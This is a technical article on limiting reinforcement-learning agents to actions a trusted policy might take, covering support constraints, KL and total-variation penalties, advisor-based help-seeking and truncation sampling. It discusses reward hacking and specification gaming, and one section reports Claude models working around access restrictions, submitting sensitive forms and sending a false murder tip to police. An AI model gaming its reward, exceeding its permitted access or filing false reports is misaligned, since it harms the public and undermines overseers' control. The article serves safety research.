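# Holding a Reinforcement-Learning Agent to Actions a Trusted Policy Might Take

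## What it means to hold an agent to a trusted policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It is never told which action was right, but over many steps it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

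A reinforcement-learning agent can do damage that no later reward makes up for, and its reward can turn out to encourage behaviour nobody wanted. One family of remedies limits the agent by reference to a trusted policy, which people already rely on to avoid the bad outcomes at issue. This might be the policy of a human demonstrator or of an older system with a good record. Designers can apply the limit in four main ways. They can forbid every action the trusted policy would never take, penalise the agent more the further its behaviour moves from the trusted policy's, or cap the ratio of the agent's probability of taking any given action to the trusted policy's. If they know the trusted policy only from a sample of its behaviour, they can forbid any action that, judging from the sample, it might never take, and have the agent ask for help when it is unsure.

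### Trial and error where errors are permanent

An agent does not simply chase the next reward. It maximises the expected value of the return, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as a discounted sum:

R = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. With γ close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

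To learn which actions bring a high return, the agent has to explore, which means trying some actions that look worse than the best one it knows. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. Another, R-max, treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it were good. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither method is designed to avoid danger. A bad exploratory action in an Atari game only lowers the score, but it can make a robot helicopter crash into the ground.

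*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example with two environments. In the first, an agent starts in state s₁. As long as it takes action a, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 each round. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and receives 0 forever, whatever it does next. State s₂ is a trap, a situation from which the agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost. The second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

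Suppose the agent does not know which of the two environments it is in. Before its first move it has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so the probability p that it opens with a must be the same in both. Over T rounds, an agent that opens with the wrong action loses about T units of reward. Its expected loss is therefore at least about (1 − p)T in the first environment and at least about pT in the second. These add up to T, so in at least one environment the agent loses about T/2 or more. This is true however the agent learns, because it can find out which environment it is in only by trying an action that may be fatal.

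Kosoy states this in terms of regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward the best policy for that environment would have gotten. A learner normally counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. When there may be a trap and the agent has no prior knowledge, its regret in at least one of the two environments grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

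Theorists have mostly avoided this problem through their assumptions. Some proofs assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the agent to the start after each one or judge each episode from wherever the earlier ones left off, so that an earlier disaster no longer counts against the agent. Kosoy points out that an algorithm that achieves such guarantees for a broad enough class of environments eventually enters every trap it encounters. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not in a spacecraft or a surgical operation, unless the simulator is accurate enough for the agent to make all its catastrophic mistakes there.

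The missing knowledge therefore has to come from outside. For any task that a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Designers can write it out as a formal specification or put a person in the loop. Kosoy does the second, with an algorithm that hands some choices to an advisor. In the two-action example, an agent that knows the advisor never enters traps needs to see the advisor choose action a only once to know which environment it is in.

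### Unknown actions and flawed rewards

In Kosoy's example, the reward matches what the designers want, the stream of 1s, and the agent fails only because it doesn't know how to get it. A trusted policy may also have to guard against a faulty reward, which is a danger even when the agent predicts the results of its actions accurately. Designers can seldom write down everything they care about, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, which may differ from what they want.

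Amodei and colleagues distinguish unsafe exploration from reward hacking using a fictional robot that cleans offices. The exploration problem is that the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but should not learn by experiment what happens when a wet mop goes into an electrical outlet. Reward hacking is a different problem: if the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. This belongs to a class of faults that persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More experience fixes exploration mistakes, but it can easily make reward hacking worse, since a better learner is better at finding cases where the reward differs from what was intended.

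*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the second danger. Its examples include a simulated humanoid that researchers rewarded for walking, which developed a crazy gait, and systems that chose social-media links to maximise clicks, which succeeded but also affected people in ways the designers had never sought. The paper also draws on a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that when resources are limited, maximising a reward that counts only some of what people value can, in plausible settings, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes by the full set of those values. If so, near-maximal reward is itself a warning sign, and a safety limit should at least keep the agent from reaching it.

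Limiting an agent to actions a trusted policy might take addresses both dangers, because the limit applies to the action, whatever led to it. If the robot never puts the mop in the outlet, it doesn't matter whether a random trial or a bad reward would have led it to do so. Cohen and colleagues require only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, so the demonstrator may be slow or mediocre at the task.

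Unwanted actions also occur in current systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a model assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about a murder to a police site, something few people with the same job would have done.

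### From written prohibitions to observed behaviour

In 2015, García and Fernández proposed a classification of safe reinforcement learning methods, which the field had no agreed way of sorting. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters, during learning or afterwards. The first group of methods changes what the agent maximises, for instance to the worst-case return or to the return minus a penalty for variance. The second keeps the same objective but changes the agent's exploration, which otherwise tends to be "blind to the risk of actions".

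Trusted policies belong to this second branch. The survey covers agents that derive a policy from a fixed set of demonstrations, and agents that ask a teacher for help when they judge they need it. The teacher can be a simple controller and needn't be an expert. The method that won a helicopter-control competition in 2009 started its search from a set of candidates that included copies of error-free teachers. Crashes carried large negative rewards, so García and Fernández infer that the winner also crashed less.

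A year later Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical research problems in AI safety, and called it arguably the most studied of them. They noted that engineers usually write the prohibition into the program. For example, a helicopter that comes too close to the ground can be programmed to override its learned policy and climb. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. An agent that runs a power grid could fail in so many ways that nobody is likely to list them all.

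Two of the alternatives in the same paper start from existing behaviour. The first uses demonstrations to supply a baseline policy and limits how far exploration may stray from it. The second uses a trusted policy and a model of the environment, and lets the agent do anything from which the trusted policy could recover, such as diving towards the ground while there is still time to pull out. This allows more exploration, but it works only if the model correctly predicts when the trusted policy can recover.

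Designers who base the limit on past behaviour don't have to list every failure. If pilots have flown for years without cutting the engine in mid-air, the limit rules out that manoeuvre, even if none of them ever thought about it. But a manoeuvre can be missing from the record because it kills people or because nobody has thought of it. The record looks the same in either case, so the limit will shut out some good new ideas along with the bad ones.

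Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, restate this dilemma for systems such as language models that answer medical questions, where imitating old behaviour is safe but too much caution discourages exploration. They also give a practical reason for limiting the change in policy, which is that an agent's probability of taking an action can be computed exactly even when the action's effect on the world is unknown. Comparing the agent's policy with a trusted one therefore requires no model of the world, provided that the trusted policy's probabilities are also available.

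### Support, divergence and ratio

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and τ(a|s) for the probability that the trusted policy does. The support of the trusted policy is the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero:

supp τ(·|s) = { a : τ(a|s) > 0 }

The support constraint keeps the agent inside that set:

if τ(a|s) = 0, then π(a|s) = 0

The constraint limits which actions the agent can take, but not how often it takes them. If the trusted policy takes an action once in a million times, that action is in the policy's support, and the constraint allows the agent to take it every time.

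The other measures take account of how likely each action is. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

KL(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ln [ π(a|s) / τ(a|s) ]

The divergence KL(π‖τ) is the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the trusted policy's. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action outside the trusted policy's support. A divergence penalty subtracts some multiple of the divergence from the reward. Reversing the order of the policies gives KL(τ‖π), which averages over the trusted policy's actions and can stay small while the agent occasionally does things that the trusted policy never would.

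Total variation distance adds up the plain differences:

TV(π, τ) = ½ Σₐ | π(a|s) − τ(a|s) |

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions.

A ratio cap limits each action separately. For some number c, at least 1,

π(a|s) ≤ c · τ(a|s) for every action a

With c = 1 the agent has to copy the trusted policy exactly, and with c = 10 it may make any action up to ten times as likely as the trusted policy does. Quantilizers, agents that sample from the best fraction of the trusted policy's actions, obey a cap of this kind. The cap includes the support constraint, because an action with zero probability under the trusted policy must also have zero probability under the agent. It also holds the KL divergence to at most ln c, since no ratio inside the average exceeds c, and Prinster and colleagues note that it bounds other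 divergences of the same family.

These measures give very different results for rare actions. If an agent choosing between two actions raises the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.51, the total variation distance is 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats and the ratio is 1.02. If it instead raises the probability of an action from one in a million to 0.01, the total variation distance is again about 0.01, but the KL divergence is 0.08 nats, some 400 times as large, and the ratio is 10,000. If the trusted policy never takes the action at all, the distance is still 0.01, while the KL divergence and the ratio are infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard KL divergence as the more safety-conscious choice, since it stays small only if outcomes that are very unlikely under the trusted policy stay very unlikely under the agent.

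All these formulas compare the policies in a single situation. To compare them over a whole run, Cohen and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the successive actions and put the products into the KL formula.

### Four actions

A single made-up situation will serve to compare the rules. The agent has four actions to choose from.

| Action | Trusted policy's probability | Proxy reward | Harm |
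|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The agent trains only on the proxy reward, not on the harm. Without a limit, an agent that has learned these rewards always takes D. The trusted policy has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 3 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.207. It takes C with probability 0.001, so its expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

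## Forbidding what the trusted policy would never do

The support constraint removes action D from the table, and no proxy reward could bring it back. The agent picks the best of the actions that remain:

choose a to maximise U(a), subject to τ(a|s) > 0

Here U(a) is the proxy reward of action a. Under this rule, no amount of reward can offset risk. That is unusual, since engineers routinely accept a one-in-a-billion chance of failure for a large enough benefit. The argument for this strictness is that a trusted policy's good record is very little evidence about actions the policy would never take.

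### Actions outside the record

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what the designers want into two parts:

U*(a) = U(a) + I(a)

U is the reward they wrote down, and I is everything they care about but left out. They can't write I down either, but they may know that the trusted policy does tolerably well by it. Carey calls the trusted policy's behaviour a k-adequate demonstration of I if

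Σₐ τ(a) · I(a) ≥ −k

The trusted policy's average unmodelled loss is at most k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations include them.

According to Carey's Theorem 6b, there is no limit to how badly an agent might do if it gives any nonzero probability to an action the trusted policy never takes and the designers know only that the demonstration is k-adequate. The paper credits the theorem to Jessica Taylor's 2016 work on quantilizers.

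1. Suppose the agent takes action x with probability p > 0, while τ(x) = 0.
2. Let I(x) = −m for some positive number m, and let I(a) = 0 for every other action.
3. The trusted policy never takes x, so its expected unmodelled reward is 0 × (−m) = 0. That is at least −k, so this I fits everything the designers know, however large m is.
4. The agent's expected unmodelled reward is −pm. As m grows, this falls without limit, and the finite reward U cannot make up for it.

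If p is one in a billion and m is 10¹⁵, the expected loss is a million. Halving p doesn't help, because m could be twice as large, so only p = 0 removes the problem. Carey concludes that published methods combining reinforcement learning with imitation, which all maximise some weighted sum of the two, can have arbitrarily severe losses if the reward is wrong, because nobody designed them to cope with such errors.

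The argument assumes that nobody knows an upper bound on the harm. If x could do at most M units of damage, the expected loss would be at most pM, and designers could accept a small enough p. Such a bound is plausible for a robot arm in a cage, but much less so for an agent that runs a power grid. The theorem also does not account for any evidence beyond the trusted policy's record, such as tests engineers may have run on an action that the policy never takes.

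The rule also fails for continuous actions. If a policy picks a steering angle from a continuous range, each exact angle has probability zero, so the rule as written would forbid them all. Carey notes that the possible loss is then unbounded for any agent that settles on a single action. Designers instead have to check whether the trusted policy ever steers close to the agent's chosen angle, which helps only if nearly identical actions have nearly identical effects.

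### An advisor who never enters traps

An agent that works alongside a person doesn't know how likely the person is to take each action. Delegative reinforcement learning, the algorithm from Kosoy's paper, lets the agent learn which actions the person might take without trying the others itself. On each round, the agent either acts or asks the person, called the advisor, for help. If it asks, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees the action and what happens next.

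Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", for some number ε between 0 and 1. In every state, a sane advisor

- never enters a trap;
- takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

With ε = 0.01, an advisor who does the best thing one time in fifty and otherwise dawdles harmlessly is good enough.

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each pairs a complete account of how the world responds to actions with a complete account of how the advisor behaves, and the advisor must be sane for the world it is paired with. For example, if the advisor in hypothesis 7 sometimes takes action a in state s, then taking a in s is not a trap in the world of hypothesis 7. The agent can therefore learn about danger just by watching the advisor.

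At first the agent gives every hypothesis the same probability. It then works in intervals of fixed length. At the start of each interval it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. But before it takes any planned action a in state s, it checks the action against all the hypotheses that survive:

a is allowed only if vₖ(a|s) > 0 for every surviving hypothesis k

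where vₖ is the advisor's policy under hypothesis k. If the advisor would never take a under even one of them, the agent asks for help. After each round it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

In the example with two environments, this check blocks both actions at the start, because the advisor never takes b in one environment and never takes a in the other. Once the agent has asked for help and seen the advisor take a, the check allows that action in every later round.

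Without the threshold η, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could block an action forever. The threshold lets the agent take calculated risks, but it may also discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy bounds the chance of that at η(N − 1), which is 0.9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001.

The agent eventually stops asking for help because each request gives it information. Suppose it asks because two groups of hypotheses, each with a combined probability of at least η, disagree about a planned action. One group implies that the advisor takes the action more than a fraction ε of the time, and the other implies that the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor helps to distinguish the groups and yields information of at least the order of ηε. With N hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of requests is at most of the order of ln N / (ηε). For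 ten hypotheses, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is about 23,000, up to a constant factor. A lower η makes the agent safer but leads to more requests.

Kosoy states the final guarantee in terms of h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and h is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent. With η and the interval length tuned to h, total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4), and with high probability the number of requests grows no faster than h^(1/4). If h is 100 million, h^(3/4) is a million and h^(1/4) is a hundred. The regret is relative to the best possible policy, so in the long run the agent can far outperform a mediocre advisor.

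The theorem makes the strong assumptions that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy's worst-case regret bound also grows with N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Ignoring the other factors, the bound is no better than the trivial one until h exceeds N⁶, which is a million rounds for ten hypotheses and 10¹⁸ for a thousand. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely among traps with a little help, but it doesn't provide a usable algorithm for an environment as complicated as a hospital.

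### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

With finitely many states, an agent that runs for long enough can ask about each of them. Outside a simulator, it will seldom meet exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore let the agent apply advice about one situation to others like it. They describe each situation as a point x in n-dimensional space, and assume what they call local generalization:

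| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the advisor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe when it takes action a in x. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm. If the agent uses advice from x′ in situation x, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is the advisor's product minus its own. A low average risk per round is not enough, because small risks add up over many rounds. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to shrink towards zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

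Their first result is that this is impossible in general. Suppose that each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that the agent faces a million of them but asks for help only 1,000 times. Suppose also that the range is divided into 30,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. Advice about one section then doesn't help the agent in any other, so it has to guess in at least 29,000 of them. With L = 1, the average risk from a wrong guess is only 1 in 120,000. But the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving them all is about 2%, while the advisor is certain to survive.

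To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the advisor's, and that this class is not too rich. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many arbitrary patterns a class can fit, and that situations do not bunch too tightly. Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, corrects the weights by asking for help at random moments, and draws a policy according to the weights to propose an action. The agent then asks for help unless it has seen the advisor take that action in a situation within a set distance of the current one. Total regret goes to zero because the weights keep wrong actions rare and the distance check limits the loss from each.

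This check is related to the support constraint. The agent acts alone only when it has seen the advisor take the same action in similar circumstances.

The 2024 paper deals with survival and ends with the question of whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can. Over T rounds, the reward the agent loses relative to the advisor and the number of times it asks for help both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe each situation. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. So when n is 10, the theorem allows the agent to ask for help in more than half the rounds, even before constants. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds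 "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

Unlike Kosoy, they handle infinitely many states and need no probabilities over complete models of the world. But their agent is guaranteed only to match the advisor, not to do as well as the best policy. It must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built.

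An advisor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the advisor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero. The agent can either do nothing or run an existing policy that works in familiar situations but might do unlimited damage elsewhere. It tries the policy only within a certain distance of familiar situations, and stops using it in any region where results show it to be harmful. Average regret goes to zero if the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the policy earns similar rewards in similar situations. No algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from familiar. The approach also needs an action that is always safe, and some settings have none, such as surgery that is already under way.

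Something similar works for agents built on language models. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) let such agents quit tasks. Under the prompt that produced the highest safety scores for nearly all the models, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks and GPT-4o quit 58%, and for most models helpfulness fell only slightly. The paper attributes the small drop to agents mostly quitting tasks they would have mishandled anyway.

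### Rare actions that the trusted policy does take

The support constraint excludes D from the four-action table. C has the highest proxy reward of the three remaining actions, so an agent that maximises the proxy reward takes C every time. Its expected harm is 1,000, compared with 1 for the trusted policy.

The constraint has still achieved something. If the unmodelled part of the reward is never positive, a k-adequate demonstration limits the loss from each permitted action:

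loss from a ≤ k / τ(a)

For C this is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, the harm in the table. So the constraint makes an otherwise unlimited possible loss finite, but the limit rises as the rarest action in the support becomes less likely. If the trusted policy had an equally low average harm but took some action once in a billion times, that action's harm could be as high as a billion.

Kosoy's agent avoids this problem by assumption, since a sane advisor never enters a trap. Few people are that reliable. A good surgeon may cut an artery by mistake once in ten thousand operations, which puts the mistake in the surgeon's support. If a faulty reward favoured the mistake, an optimiser under the support constraint would make it every time.

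One fix is to forbid every action that the trusted policy takes with probability below some threshold t. With t = 0.01, the agent can't take C, so it takes B and does no harm. More generally, the loss from any permitted action is at most k/t, which is 100 here. But the threshold also forbids every good action that the trusted policy takes less than 1% of the time, and someone has to choose t.

### Thresholds in language models

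If the trusted policy is a language model, designers need a threshold from the start. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and its output layer, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so the model gives every token some probability at every step. Every possible text is therefore within the model's support, and the support constraint, taken literally, forbids nothing.

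Training also pushes models to put a little probability on every word. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that a model's loss on an observed word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, which goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. They treat the model as a mixture of the true distribution of human text and a nearly uniform one. If so, the support of the true distribution still exists, and the task is to recover it from the model.

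Engineers already use truncation rules, which do roughly this. Each one keeps a set of tokens, gives the rest zero probability and rescales what remains.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable | k |
| Top-p | The smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | p |
| Min-p | Those at least a set fraction as probable as the top token | The fraction |
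| Epsilon | Those with a probability above ε | ε |

These rules can forbid too much in opposite situations. Hewitt and colleagues found that after the word "Donald", the model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Top-p with p = 0.95 therefore forbids every other continuation, even though Donald is a common name. An epsilon threshold of 0.0003 handles such cases better, but it forbids too many words after "The". Top-p allows over ten thousand words there, and ε would have to be impractically small to do the same. Hewitt and colleagues propose eta-sampling, which lowers the threshold when the model's probabilities are widely spread.

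*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a threshold that provably removes every token whose true probability is zero. The proof assumes that the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than δ, which means the model gives each token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The true probabilities of the possible tokens sum to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least e^(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for any impossible token, so a threshold at or above that level removes every impossible token.

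The quantity 1 − e^(−δ) is the largest fraction by which the model underestimates any token's probability. If that fraction is 20%, the threshold that carries the guarantee is 0.2, which leaves at most four tokens to choose from. For ε = 0.0003, the guarantee holds only if the model never underestimates a token by more than 0.03% of its true probability. In Hewitt and colleagues' mixture, if the uniform part has a weight of 20% and covers 50,000 tokens, an impossible token gets a probability of at most 0.2 / 50,000 = 0.000004. This threshold is 50,000 times smaller than 0.2 because Hewitt and colleagues' proof assumes that the error is spread out, while the first proof allows for all of it falling on a single token.

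Both papers also accept that a threshold will remove some tokens that people use, because a token's true probability can be arbitrarily small. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) proposes measuring this as an exclusion rate, the share of words in human text that a rule would have forbidden.

Many systems also apply a temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier when it is below 1. Whether they apply it before or after truncation affects which tokens the rule forbids. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that the program llama.cpp truncates first by default, while the transformers library applies the temperature first. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, a token needs a probability of 0.9 to exclude all others if truncation comes first, but 0.823 is enough if the temperature comes first. *p-less Sampling* (2025) computes the threshold from the whole distribution at each step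 instead of using a hand-picked setting, although the formula is still a human choice.

Hewitt and colleagues tuned the threshold in each rule to maximise MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing, not to prevent harm. People also write a lot of dangerous text, and when a harmful continuation is likely, every rule in the table can allow it.

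## Penalising distance from the trusted policy

The support constraint lets the agent in the four-action table take C every time, and a threshold that removes C also removes every good action that is equally rare. A divergence penalty has no such cut-off. The rarer an action is under the trusted policy, the more it costs the agent to take it often, but the agent can still do so if the reward is high enough. With KL divergence, the agent maximises

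Σₐ π(a|s) · U(a) − w · KL(π‖τ)

where w is a weight that the designers choose.

This penalty spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for turning raw language models into assistants. People compare pairs of responses, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. They then train the language model to score well. The reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that only maximises the score may exploit them. The usual objective, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is therefore the score minus a KL penalty for distance from a reference policy, often the same language model before this stage of training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to control theory of the mid-2000s, and its use in language models to work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. With w =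 0, the objective doesn't refer to the original model, so training can erase abilities the model already had.

The penalty is also easy to compute. For each token the agent writes, the program subtracts the logarithm of the reference policy's probability from the logarithm of the agent's and multiplies the difference by w. Nobody has to list forbidden outputs or predict their effects. But the program must keep a frozen copy of the reference model in memory, which later became one reason for dropping the penalty.

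### The optimal policy

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula:

π*(a|s) = τ(a|s) · exp(U(a)/w) / Z

Z = Σₐ τ(a|s) · exp(U(a)/w)

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that π* is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives U(a) = w · ln[π*(a|s)/τ(a|s)] + w · ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the terms in τ and leaves

w · ln Z − w · KL(π‖π*)

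The agent can't change the first term. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) both build training algorithms around this formula.

Applied to the four-action table, it gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected proxy reward | Expected harm |
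|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Agent, w = 5 | 85.4% | 14.0% | 0.6% | 0 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Agent, w = 2 | 71.5% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 0 | 2.1 | 71 |
| Agent, w = 1 | 9.2% | 7.5% | 83.2% | 0 | 8.6 | 832 |

When w is very large, the agent reproduces the trusted policy. As w approaches zero, the agent moves all its probability to C, as it would under the support constraint. Between these extremes, a small change in w can change the probabilities a lot, because the reward is in an exponent. Halving w from 2 to 1 makes C almost twelve times as likely.

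No weight on the KL penalty works well here. The agent takes B at most 23% of the time, because any weight low enough to favour B over A also starts to favour C. A threshold of 0.01 makes the agent take B every time, for a reward of 3 and no harm. The penalty is useful when rare actions are sometimes good and their rewards are not much exaggerated, but C is not a good action and its reward is much exaggerated.

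Cohen and colleagues had trouble choosing the penalty's weight when they trained a language model to play a teacher. Once the agent found a strategy that was rewarding enough, a fixed penalty per token no longer restrained it, and a penalty heavy enough to do so kept it from learning at all. So they switched to a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

### Direction of the divergence

D's probability stays at zero for every weight, even if its proxy reward were 10¹⁰⁰, because the formula multiplies by the trusted policy's probability, which is zero for D. Any agent with finite KL(π‖τ) therefore satisfies the support constraint. When the trusted policy is a language model, every token has some probability, so the penalty discourages unlikely events but doesn't rule them out. Making an event certain adds ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence, where p is the event's probability under the trusted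 policy. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, that is about 21 nats, so with w = 1 the agent makes it happen if doing so raises the reward by more than 21.

Because the penalty increases gradually with distance from the trusted policy, it also works for continuous actions, where the support constraint had problems. Suppose a trusted driver's steering angle follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. For an agent with the same spread but centred 4 degrees away, the penalty is 4²/(2 × 2²) = 2 nats. At 20 degrees away, it is 50 nats. The penalty is infinite for an agent that always picks one exact angle, so the agent has to keep some randomness.

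But the penalty becomes very large if the trusted policy has almost no spread. If both policies have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a 4-degree difference between their means gives a penalty of 800 nats. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed that such small spreads make training slow and unstable, and that common ways of copying a demonstrator produce these small spreads in unfamiliar situations.

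All this depends on the order of the two policies. If designers penalise KL(τ‖π) instead, the average excludes D, because the trusted policy never takes it. The agent is penalised only for taking A, B and C less often than the trusted policy does. With w = 5, the optimal agent then takes D about 95% of the time. The expected harm is about 950,000, compared with 6 under KL(π‖τ) with the same weight.

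Engineers who train one model to imitate another choose between the same two directions of KL divergence. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that KL(teacher‖student) makes the student keep some probability on everything the teacher might do, including the teacher's less confident behaviour. As a compromise, it considers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both policies with their average. That divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, so if it were used as a safety penalty, the agent would lose at most 0.69w for taking D every time.

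### Total variation

Total variation distance is an even worse choice. With a budget of 0.1, the agent can move 10 percentage points of probability from A to D. Its expected proxy reward rises from 1.2 to 11.1, and its expected harm rises from 1 to about 100,000. Replacing the budget with a penalty doesn't help. Each unit of probability moved to D gains at least 90 in reward, which outweighs the penalty at w = 5, so the agent moves all of it there.

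Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 2. Under a limit on total variation distance, the agent's best policy makes an action more likely than the trusted policy does only if that action is optimal for the proxy reward. If a policy made a suboptimal action more likely, the agent could move some of that extra probability to the best action. This would raise the reward without increasing the distance, so the original policy could not have been the best one.

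The theorem holds even if designers know the trusted policy perfectly. It is worrying because, with a flawed reward, the action with the highest proxy reward may be the one the limit is supposed to prevent. A limit on total variation caps how much probability the agent can move, but the agent moves the full amount allowed to that action.

### Errors with heavy tails

KL divergence can also fail with a perfectly known trusted policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true value plus error:

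U = V + X

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines how often the trusted policy's behaviour produces very large errors in the proxy reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, which makes extreme values less rare than they would be under an exponential distribution. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, there are policies whose KL divergence from the trusted policy approaches zero while their proxy reward grows without limit and their true value does not improve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

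The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a large number t, and let p(t) be the probability that the trusted policy gets a proxy reward above t.
2. Raise that probability to c/t for some constant c, and scale down everything else slightly to make room.
3. The agent now gets more than t with probability c/t, which adds roughly c or more to its expected reward.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

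Suppose that p(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the agent raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, and its divergence from the trusted policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it raises the probability of an even rarer event to one in 100,000, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The expected reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. With larger values of c and t, the gain can be arbitrarily large. The agent behaves almost exactly like the trusted policy, except in rare cases of extreme error.

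"Catastrophic" here means that training achieved nothing, not that it caused a disaster. But the same construction works with harm in place of reward, so if harm under the trusted policy is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence puts no limit on the agent's expected harm.

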